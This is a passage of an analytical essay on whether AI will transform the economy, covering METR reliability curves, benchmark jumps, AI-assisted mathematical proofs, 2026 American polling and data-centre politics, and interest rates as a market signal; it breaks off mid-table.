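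White thinks AI tools are useful but badly oversold, and that their benefits don't justify the energy they use, the underpaid labour they rely on or the jobs they eliminate. She also doubts that much of what they do well needs doing. For example, if people want only the AI's summary of a meeting, an email could have replaced the meeting.

Her examples date from the spring of 2024 and are now outdated, but her reason for expecting the weakness to last doesn't depend on the date. She argues that a program that produces likely text can offer at best a mixture of other people's thinking.

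The models were much better by 2026, but *Things Aren't Changing That Fast* (2026) makes a related complaint about their effects. Dentists, plumbers and schoolteachers usually say that AI hasn't changed their jobs much. The people who talk most about AI build it, fund it or report on it, and they assume that everyone else's experience is like theirs. Programming is the exception. In about a month, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy went from writing 80 per cent of his code by hand to having agents help with 80 per cent of it. The essay guesses that 10 to 20 per cent of software engineers have had a similar experience, and that engineers make up about 1 per cent of the workforce. That would be one or two workers in a thousand. But the essay expects everyone else to catch up, either gradually or all at once.

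### How far the systems fall short

A time horizon usually describes success half the time, which hides how unreliable a model can be. METR put the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March 2026, at 16 hours or more. The 80 per cent horizon was only about 3.1 hours. METR fits a curve to each model's results, in which success depends on how long a task takes a skilled person:

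*success rate = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^b]*

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and *b* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The two figures for Mythos imply that *b* is about 0.84, which gives these results:

| Success rate | Length of task for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 16 hours |
| 80 per cent | 3.1 hours |
| 90 per cent | 71 minutes |
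| 95 per cent | 29 minutes |
| 99 per cent | 4 minutes |

*The last three rows extend the curve beyond METR's published figures.*

So if a job can tolerate at most one failure in a hundred, a model that completes half of all two-day tasks may be safe to leave unsupervised only on tasks that take a few minutes. The extended rows are rough, since a few faulty tasks in the test would make a model look less reliable than it is. The true gap between the first two rows could also be wider, because 16 hours is a minimum.

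Tests of paid remote work have produced some of the lowest scores. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety launched in October 2025, consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game design. At the launch, the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of them to a standard that a reasonable client would accept. That agent is more than a year out of date, so its score doesn't describe current systems, but it does provide a baseline for measuring progress.

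Agents have also done poorly at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the original authors may have been harsh judges of attempts at their own questions, but the agents evidently needed more than engineering skill.

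The evidence from software companies is harder to interpret. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose findings MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match. One explanation is that much of the extra code was poor. Another is that coding is only part of the work of producing a release. If it took 36 per cent of the effort and became 2.8 times as fast, with everything else unchanged, releases would rise by about 30 per cent even if the new code were as good as the old. The download figures are consistent with both explanations, and also with the possibility that users have limited time for new software.

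McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) reports that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, while the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. That is disappointing for a technology that has attracted so much investment. But the figure doesn't measure the size of the effect, so it would stay the same even if the firms that already benefited were benefiting twice as much. Competition can also force firms to pass the gains on to customers, so AI could be working well without raising anyone's profits.

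The claim that AI does mediocre work in ordinary use is broadly fair for long tasks that nobody checks and for research that requires judgement. The figures for firms are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because they would look the same if firms were just slow to reorganise around AI.

### When cheap and middling is enough

Machine-made cotton shows that a product doesn't have to be excellent to change the world. The first spinning jennies made yarn too weak for the lengthwise threads of a cloth, and for decades the finest muslin still came from hand spinners in India. But machine yarn was cheap, and the price of fine British cotton yarn fell from 38 shillings a pound in 1786 to about 7 shillings twenty years later. Ordinary families could afford washable clothes, and in time hand spinners and then hand weavers lost their livelihoods.

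AI may be having a similar effect on beginners in office jobs, since much of their work is middling too. In an update whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Other things may have contributed to this gap, but we would expect it if employers were using AI in place of trainees.

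The comparison with cloth is limited because a shopper can inspect a shirt before buying it, and a loose thread in one shirt does no harm to the next. Office work often has many steps, and a mistake in one can ruin the rest. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory on this in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a project has ten steps and each goes right 90 per cent of the time, the whole project succeeds only 35 per cent of the time. If each step goes right 99 per cent of the time, the project succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

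Errors compound over the steps of a project, which is the best reason to think that transformation requires more than middling work. But compounding also means that a model can become useful suddenly. If its success rate on each step rises from 90 to 99 per cent, it looks only slightly better to someone who tries one step, yet it completes 2.6 times as many ten-step projects in which every step must succeed.

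Mediocre AI could also transform life for the worse, as in the scenario "Slopworld 2035". It begins with a property developer who uses a chatbot to design a block of flats. The basement is in the wrong place for the pipes, there is no boiler room, and black mould grows in the flats. The design is so cheap that the developer still makes more money than he would have with an architect. Because of a housing shortage, the tenants have little choice but to live with the faults. Other companies then replace therapists, teachers and air traffic controllers in the same way, until an AI warning system mistakes balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

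The scenario's author considers it very unlikely, because the public would have to tolerate far worse services than it does now and a few rich people would have to be able to ignore voters. The block of flats is believable, because middling work can spread when the person who chooses it doesn't have to live with it. In a real case from the story's notes, a freelance translator's client now sends her machine translations to "proofread" at a lower rate, although correcting them takes nearly as long as translating from scratch.

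Unless they include nuclear war, these effects look more like the internet's than the industrial revolution's. Cheap, mediocre work can lower wages, close off careers and make many services worse without multiplying economic output. So the objection is probably right that transformation in Karnofsky's sense requires better work than most people now get from AI.

### How long earlier shortfalls lasted

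The claim that the shortfall will persist has the weakest record. Three measures that once showed AI doing badly changed within about a year:

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5 per cent (July 2025) | 97.6 per cent (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5 per cent (March 2026) | 62.7 per cent (September 2026) |
| METR's 50 per cent time horizon | 1 hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released February 2025) | at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, tested March 2026) |

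FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) describes a revision that corrected errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4, down from 50. Some models may therefore have lost marks for correct answers in 2025. But even if errors were as common in Tier 4 as in the whole set, and every one caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, the July 2025 score would still have been below 50 per cent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish strong models.

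ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive puzzles, like video games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what it remembers, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI. The lower score is the fair one for comparing models, but the gap means that much of the remaining weakness lay in the software around the model, which is easier to improve than the model itself.

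METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its test contains too few tasks that long, and a correction in March 2026 lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Neither problem comes close to explaining a sixteenfold rise.

On the same trend, high reliability would lag behind 50 per cent reliability by years rather than decades. If horizons double every four months, as several recent estimates suggest, and the shape of the curve stays the same, the 80 per cent horizon would reach 16 hours about nine months after the 50 per cent horizon does, and the 99 per cent horizon would reach it a little over two and a half years after. If horizons double only every seven months, as they did between 2019 and 2025, the 99 per cent horizon would lag by about four and a half years. The main doubt is whether a curve from tidy software tasks applies to jobs with vague instructions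 and customers who change their minds.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

The mathematical results of 2026 are better evidence than benchmarks against the idea that AI can only recombine what people have written, because they solved problems whose answers, unlike those of benchmark questions, nobody already knew. They also arrived sooner than informed people expected. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out on 20 November. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that superforecasters had given only a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis.

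Any assessment of these claims depends on Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Lean confirms that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file. Lean can't confirm that this statement matches the famous problem, and it doesn't help anyone understand the argument.

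| Claim | Announced by | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down | OpenAI, 8 September | Lean proof is public but differs from the written paper |
| 372 groups of results in 722 papers | OpenAI, 6 October | Lean proofs for fewer than half; three papers withdrawn |
| The Kakeya conjecture holds in every dimension, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | OpenAI, 26 October | Proofs are public for experts to study |
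| Yang–Mills theory, a foundation of particle physics, exists mathematically | OpenAI, 26 October | The 1,147-page proof was still secret in early November |
| The Riemann hypothesis is true | Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, 20 November | Several independent programs accept the Lean proof; no complete readable version |

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to develop a point where the motion becomes infinitely violent. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that they do when an outside force acts on the fluid, a case the official statement of the problem allows. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to The Week's *Proof*.

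A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then found that the Lean code didn't correspond to the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen nonetheless thinks the code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. This would be a strange mistake for a human mathematician, and it shows that verifying one proof can make people wrongly trust another. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on the same problem. They had been working on it before OpenAI, and some mathematicians accuse OpenAI of drawing on their unpublished work. OpenAI denies this.

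OpenAI produced its October papers by giving a model about 4,000 problems and publishing the results it considered significant. The average result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT's most expensive service, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The independent mathematicians OpenAI consulted on the release have not endorsed the findings. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that 300 main results have a Lean proof, or about 42 per cent of the papers. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that within a day, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Those 17 papers reflect only the errors that someone found at once, so the full error rate may be higher than 17 in 722,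 which would be an excellent rate.

The Riemann hypothesis has by far the strongest verification. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at points on a particular line. The position of those points determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof.

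Four checks supported the proof. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined it long before. Dozens of people ran the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is the one in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the argument. Two of these checkers have a formal proof that they can't accept a false argument, provided that standard set theory is sound. The proof could be wrong only if all of these programs failed together.

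The proof is still hard for people to read. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a written version would run to 60,000 pages. Alpöge had put it at more than 250,000 but then admitted that the number was a joke. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the code to about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked the short version and found no errors. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each Millennium problem, has not decided whether to award the prize. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute welcomes the formal proof but expects the route to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous.

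It is uncertain how much of this was Claude's work, because Alpöge has not published his prompts or said how much computing power he used. He says that he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting and found a replacement for the step that doesn't carry over, and that Claude then worked out crucial parts that he doesn't yet fully understand. White could still call the result a mixture of other people's ideas, as most mathematics is, but nobody had managed to combine them for 167 years. If such a mixture can settle the Riemann hypothesis, calling a model's output a mixture is no longer a reason to expect little from it.

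Some mathematicians dismiss the achievement because of how it was reached. In The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, Eugenia Cheng compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering. She may be right about mathematics, which people pursue partly for understanding, but economic effects depend on getting the result. A more relevant limit is that the proof itself will change few lives, because mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true.

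### Where a computer can mark the answer

These results and the rejected research papers come from the same few months. Both are easier to explain if Patel is right that AI improves fastest where it can practise on problems whose answers can be checked. Progress would then be slower where quality is a matter of taste or depends on the situation. *Things Aren't Changing That Fast* argues that programming changed first partly because it has clear criteria for success.

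Checking also helps after training, because a cheap check can make an unreliable model valuable. If an attempt costs *a*, a check costs *k*, and a share *p* of attempts succeed, the average cost of one good result is:

*(a + k) ÷ p*

Suppose an AI's attempt at a job costs $30 and one in ten attempts succeeds. If a computer can check each attempt for $1, a good result costs $310 on average. If an expert has to spend five hours checking each attempt at $100 an hour, it costs $5,300. When a person would charge $2,000 for the same job, the AI is far cheaper with computer checks, but with expert checks it becomes cheaper only if its success rate passes about 27 per cent.

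OpenAI's October release looks like the first case. It contained one group of results for roughly every eleven problems the model attempted. Some of the other attempts may have solved problems too minor to publish, but even if most failed, they did little harm because nobody had to read them. In a law office, a partner would lose a week reading ten bad drafts for every good one. A model with a mediocre success rate can therefore still produce extraordinary results, depending on who has to find the failures.

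In the Riemann proof project, Claude could help shorten the code more than two hundredfold because a computer could check that each shorter version was still valid, but no program can check that an explanation is clear. Alpöge said he couldn't produce a readable written version. Rubinstein is writing an account of the ideas with help from Claude and two other AI tools. By 22 November it had reached 265 pages and was still incomplete.

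This explanation describes where progress is slow, but progress can still continue there. Taste is at least partly trainable, since expert readers came to prefer AI imitations of award-winning authors after the models were trained on those authors' books. Being easy to check also doesn't guarantee that work is useful. A computer can test whether a program runs but not whether anyone wants it, which may be why so much new code led to so few extra downloads. Most jobs mix work that is easy to check with work that isn't. An architect's structural calculations are easy to check, but perhaps only people who have built in that climate know that the flats will get damp.

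Nobody knows how far AI's skill at problems with checkable answers carries over to other problems. Understanding AI says models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A few days after the Riemann proof, Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that AI could soon contribute more to progress than people in nearly every field. According to Common Dreams, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein replied that there was no risk of superintelligence at all. Proving a theorem doesn't establish either claim. The fast rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3, whose puzzles are meant to be unfamiliar, is some evidence that skills carry over, but a computer can check the answers to those puzzles too.

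The objection therefore no longer holds for AI's work in general, but a narrower version survives. Its defenders can say that AI may stay mediocre for a long time at work that only people can judge, and that such work makes up much of the economy. To be confident of this, they would also need to believe that researchers won't find better ways to train models on such work, despite a strong commercial incentive to look for them.

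### How much a shortfall should change the estimate

Middling results from AI in ordinary use in 2026 are almost equally likely whether or not a transformation is coming by 2050, so they should change an estimate of its probability only a little. A visitor to an American factory in 1900 would have found electric motors unimpressive too, though they later transformed manufacturing.

Suppose a reader gives transformation by 2050 a one in three chance, and that results like today's had an 80 per cent chance of appearing if transformation is coming and a 95 per cent chance if it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, the reader's estimate falls from about 33 per cent to about 30 per cent. Even this small reduction partly double counts the evidence, because the forecasters behind the original estimate already knew that AI makes mistakes.

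The evidence against transformation would be stronger if the shortfall lasted. If AI still did only middling work in most offices in 2031, a reader might think this had a 30 per cent chance of happening if a transformation were coming and a 90 per cent chance if not. A one-in-three chance of transformation would then fall to about one in seven. Mathematics scores would be little help in judging whether the shortfall had lasted. Better evidence would be whether researchers accept the papers that agents write about their own questions, and whether clients pay for the projects that agents deliver.

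## What the public, voters and markets expect

Most American voters expect AI to change how people live, though most also find it of little use in their own lives. In a Fox News poll of 1,004 registered voters, conducted from 28 February to 2 March 2026, 53 per cent thought AI would change life "a lot" in the next few years, up from 43 per cent in 2023. Another 34 per cent expected it to change life "some". Yet 53 per cent also found AI not very useful or not at all useful in their own daily lives. At least 40 per cent must therefore have expected some or a lot of change despite finding AI of little use themselves.

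"A lot" could cover very different expectations, though. Ines, the hospital bookkeeper who expected faster invoices and driverless taxis, could have chosen that answer, and it would have been a sound answer about the mobile phone in 2005. Only 12 per cent expected little or no change, so few voters dismiss AI as a fad, but the poll doesn't show how many expect a transformation in Karnofsky's sense.

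### More fear of extinction than hope of productivity

From 9 to 13 October 2026, ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 2,545 American adults about AI's possible effects. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 57 per cent said AI was bad for society and 42 per cent said it was good. Respondents were less negative about AI's effect on them personally, which 50 per cent called good and 49 per cent called bad.

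| Possible effect of AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| *See a "high risk" of:* | |
| Hacking of secure computer systems | 73 per cent |
| Loss of many jobs | 65 per cent |
| People losing the ability to decide without AI | 62 per cent |
| More economic inequality | 54 per cent |
| Human extinction | 33 per cent |
| *See a "big chance" of:* | |
| Easier everyday tasks | 34 per cent |
| American dominance in AI | 30 per cent |
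| More productive people | 20 per cent |
| Many new jobs | 13 per cent |

More people see a high risk of extinction from AI than see a big chance that it will make people more productive, and 38 per cent see little or no chance that it will do so. An AI capable of killing everyone could presumably also help people work more productively. Economists who expect a transformation would find these answers very strange, because in their models nearly everything else follows from higher productivity.

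Some of the oddity comes from the wording. A 10 per cent chance of extinction counts as high, while a 10 per cent chance of higher productivity does not. Respondents may also have taken "more productive" to mean that they would get more done, rather than that the economy would produce more with fewer workers. But 65 per cent expect AI to eliminate many jobs, and if machines do that work instead, output per remaining worker has to rise. Many people seem to have accepted parts of the transformation without connecting them.

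### How the choice of answers changes the result

When Reuters and Ipsos asked a similar question about society three weeks earlier, a much smaller share, 39 per cent, thought AI was having a negative effect, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Another 11 per cent thought the effect was positive. The other half weren't sure or didn't answer, whereas almost everyone in the ABC poll chose one or the other.

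The Reuters figure does not show that most Americans have no objection to AI. Among people who expressed a view, 78 per cent were negative in the Reuters poll, compared with 58 per cent in ABC's. People with a mildly favourable impression may be especially likely to say they don't know when given that option.

Questions about extinction are at least as sensitive. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a September 2026 survey by Politico and Public First that gave 2,064 adults a graded choice. In it, 17 per cent said AI will "almost certainly" destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent saw a moderate one. The share who are worried could therefore be reported as anything from 17 per cent to 63 per cent, depending on which groups are counted. The top two groups total 37 per cent, close to the 33 per cent in the ABC poll.

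Even the 17 per cent is hard to take literally. People who were almost certain that AI would kill their children would presumably talk about little else. Some may have meant that AI will destroy humanity centuries from now, and others may have chosen the strongest answer to show how much they dislike AI companies.

Wording also affects what people want done. More people support a pause, which evidently sounds temporary, than a complete stop. When Public First asked whether to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 48 per cent agreed and 31 per cent wanted it to continue. In the Reuters poll, 55 per cent thought slowing down would be a good thing and 13 per cent a bad thing. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports from a survey in the same month that very few people want to stop AI completely, because most think the United States has to keep ahead of China.

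Comparing answers to the same question over time is safer. In March 2026, 55 per cent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). The Reuters figure for a negative effect on society rose from 36 to 39 per cent between August and September, a change within the margin of error. In an annual survey with Bentley University, Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had cooled, most of all among young adults, after improving for two years.

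Young people's dislike of AI doesn't seem to come from not using it. In the ABC poll, 65 per cent of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over. But in the Fox News poll, men under 45 were the most likely to find AI useful, and voters aged 65 and over were among the least likely. People can find a tool useful and still wish that nobody had it, as many parents do with smartphones.

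### Where the public and the experts differ

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) is the best direct comparison of the two groups. In the second half of 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 people in the United States who work on AI, asking both groups many of the same questions.

| Expectation | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
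| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 17 per cent | 56 per cent |
| AI will benefit them personally | 24 per cent | 76 per cent |
| AI will improve how people do their jobs over 20 years | 23 per cent | 73 per cent |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64 per cent | 39 per cent |

Experts were far more hopeful than the public, as people who choose to work on a technology usually are, and they were less likely to expect job losses. If we measure seriousness by expected disruption at work, the public took AI more seriously than the experts did.

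Public optimism about AI has hardly changed since. The Washington Stand's *Americans’ Approval of Artificial Intelligence Is Plummeting* (2026) mentions a more recent Pew poll in which 16 per cent expected AI's effect to be positive. If the question was the same, the share fell by one percentage point, which doesn't justify the word "plummeting".

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports a survey on AI's likely effects in 13 areas. More people expected harm than good in every area except medical research, by 46 points for jobs and 63 points for privacy. For medical research, 57 per cent expected a positive effect and 16 per cent a negative one. Medical research is also one of the areas where AI could do most to change the long-run measures that Muehlhauser charted, so the public's hopes here match the case for transformation quite well.

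The public and AI researchers may be closer on extinction than on anything else. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance, depending on how the question was worded. Nobody knows what probability the public would call a "high risk", but if it is anything over 10 per cent, the 33 per cent in the ABC poll would make the public slightly less worried than the researchers.

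Pew's comparison and the ABC poll cover only whether the change will be good or bad, not how large it will be. The closest thing to an expert figure on size comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which gave a roughly 70 per cent chance that by 2040 the change will be at least as large as the one electricity brought. The voters who expect "a lot" of change may well agree, but the questions differ too much to tell.

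### Other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew asked adults in 25 countries how they felt about its growing use in daily life. In the median country, 34 per cent were more concerned than excited and 16 per cent were more excited than concerned, with most of the rest feeling both equally. About half of adults in the United States and Italy were mainly concerned, compared with 16 per cent in South Korea. In the median country, 14 per cent had heard nothing about AI.

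Ipsos has found an even wider range. In its 2024 survey, which Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* summarises, 83 per cent of respondents in China, 80 per cent in Indonesia and 77 per cent in Thailand thought AI products did more good than harm. The figure was 39 per cent in the United States and 36 per cent in the Netherlands. Ipsos surveys people online, so its respondents in poorer countries are mostly educated people in cities, who may be keener on technology than other people there. But this can't explain all the difference, since Pew also found little worry in South Korea, where nearly everyone is online.

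In a 2023 Ipsos survey of people in 31 countries, 66 per cent agreed that AI products would profoundly change their daily lives within three to five years, up from 60 per cent the year before. "Profoundly" is a strong word, but the question was about each person's own daily life, so someone might have agreed because they expected their phone to translate foreign menus.

### What voters put first

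Americans give AI much less weight when they vote than their fears about it would suggest. Before the congressional elections of November 2026, Pew Research Center asked registered voters how important each of 16 issues was to their vote (*Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026). AI was "very important" to 44 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the economy. It ranked eleventh, just behind abortion and gun policy and slightly ahead of the environment and climate.

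A list like this makes every issue on it look more important. Adding up the 16 percentages shows that the average voter called about eight of the issues very important. *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the last days of the campaign in which people had to choose just one. In that poll, 48 per cent chose the cost of living, 26 per cent democratic norms and 13 per cent immigration, which leaves at most about 13 per cent for AI and every other issue together. Yet 42 per cent of people in the same poll rated limits on building data centres, which house the computers that run AI, as very important or the most important issue.

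| Poll | Task for voters | AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, before the election | Rate AI, one of 16 issues | 44 per cent "very important" |
| Reuters/Ipsos, before the election | Rate limits on data centres | 42 per cent "very" or "most" important |
| Reuters/Ipsos, before the election | Name the top issue | At most about 13 per cent |
| CNN, before the election | Name the top concern | At most 10 per cent |
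| NBC News exit poll | Rate data centres as a factor in the vote | 23 per cent "crucial", 33 per cent "major" |

CNN's own pre-election poll is consistent with the lower figures. Corruption in government (19 per cent) and the state of democracy (18 per cent) were the only issues besides the economy that more than a tenth of voters named as their main concern, according to a Romanian account, Antena 3's *CNN*. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that living costs also ranked well ahead of AI as a concern in an Associated Press survey.

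The exit polls seem to show a much bigger role for AI. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that NBC found 23 per cent of voters considered data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent considered them a "major" factor. They add that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy still topped voters' concerns. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise reports that the issue was a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial one.

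These two reports probably shouldn't count as separate evidence. CBS News explained in 2025 that the polling firm SSRS carried out a single survey for that year's elections on behalf of ABC, the Associated Press, CBS, CNN, Fox News and NBC. If the networks kept this arrangement in 2026, NBC and CBS were describing the same interviews.

NBC and CBS also use different terms. NBC's figures, as Nazzaro and Frazin report them, are for "data centers", while CBS writes of "AI data centers". A voter who hates the noise from a nearby data center and a voter who fears losing control of the world to machines could both have called the issue crucial.

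One reason people give AI so little weight may be that most don't expect it to take their own job. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, September 2026) reported that 27 per cent of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete. This was 7 points more than a year earlier, but far below the 65 per cent of adults who see a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs. In CBS News's September survey, workers similarly tended to think that AI would reduce the number of jobs but make their own easier.

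When Pew surveyed 5,103 adults about national problems in April 2026, economic issues dominated the ranking. *Americans See Health Care Costs, Inflation as Big Problems Facing the Nation* (Shepard, 2026) notes growing concern about the cost of health care. Someone who can't pay for a hospital visit now can reasonably give that priority over what AI might do in 2040 when voting, particularly if neither party seems to have an answer. In the ABC poll, 49 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI.

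### Data centres as a substitute for AI

In the 2026 elections, voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to restrict data centre construction, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a campaign group called the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent both people's fear of being replaced by AI and rising energy prices. If he is right, planning disputes over data centres conceal a good deal of concern about AI transforming human life.

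People's own explanations mostly don't support him. In August 2026, researchers surveyed 1,000 adults and found that 65 per cent opposed data centres in their communities, according to their article republished by Talking Points Memo. Asked why in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent the quality of life nearby and 10 per cent the cost of electricity and water. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the AI industry. Similarly, RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll in which 29 per cent chose higher electricity costs as their greatest concern about AI, 24 per cent blackouts and 21 per cent job losses.

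These answers might understate people's worry about AI itself, because a local council can act on complaints about noise and water, and people learn to give such reasons at public meetings. CBS News found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good were more opposed to a local data centre. But the Annenberg survey found that regular AI users were less negative than other people about AI and no less negative about data centres. In the ABC poll, 72 per cent opposed a data centre in their own community and 57 per cent called AI bad for society, so at least 15 per cent opposed a local data centre without calling AI bad for society.

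Much of the opposition to data centers would probably exist even if they weren't used for AI. The exit polls show that AI's physical presence has become an election issue, but not that voters have begun to consider whether AI will transform human life.

### What interest rates would show

Most people can do little about a belief that AI will transform the world. In the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who worries about self-driving trucks, says, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Investors have more choice, and in *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed inferring their expectations from interest rates. They developed the method in a later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*.

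Their argument starts from the fact that people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Lenders can then charge more. Economists summarise this in a formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation:

*r = ρ + θg*

Here *ρ* is impatience, the extra return people want just for waiting, and *g* is the growth they expect in their spending. The number *θ* measures how quickly an additional dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If *θ* is 1, an additional dollar is worth half as much to someone whose spending has doubled.

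Suppose *ρ* is 1 per cent and *θ* is 1. If people expect spending to grow by 2 per cent a year, the real interest rate should be 1 + 2, or 3 per cent. If they expect explosive growth of 30 per cent, it should be 31 per cent. Before counting impatience, a dollar next year would then be worth only about 77 cents today to a saver (1 ÷ 1.3). With impatience included, the saver would need to get back about $1.31 to lend a dollar for a year.

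Fear of extinction should also raise interest rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. The formula adds the yearly chance of extinction to the interest rate. The Straits Times quotes Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent. A 10 per cent chance over a decade is about 1 per cent a year, so an investor who agreed with him would want roughly one more percentage point of interest. Rates should therefore rise whether investors are hopeful or fearful about advanced AI, so this test can't distinguish between the two.

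Governments sell bonds whose payments rise with inflation, which makes real interest rates easy to observe. In 2025, 30-year US government bonds of this kind yielded roughly 2.5 per cent, close to the 3 per cent that goes with ordinary growth and far below 31 per cent. Rates were even lower when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published their essay, which concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years, whether it turned out well or badly. They also compared countries and found that real interest rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth, which gives the formula some empirical support.

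### What a one-in-three chance would do

The test is less powerful than the contrast between 3 and 31 per cent suggests. A 30-year bond would yield 31 per cent only if investors were certain that explosive growth would start at once and last for 30 years, which hardly anyone expects.

Suppose instead that spending grows by 2 per cent a year for 20 years, and that there may then be a boom of 30 per cent a year for ten years. After 30 years, people's spending would be about 20 times its present level with the boom, and 1.8 times without it. With the same values of *ρ* and *θ*, a bond that makes a single payment after 30 years would have these yields:

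| Chance of the boom | Real yield on the 30-year bond |
|---|---|
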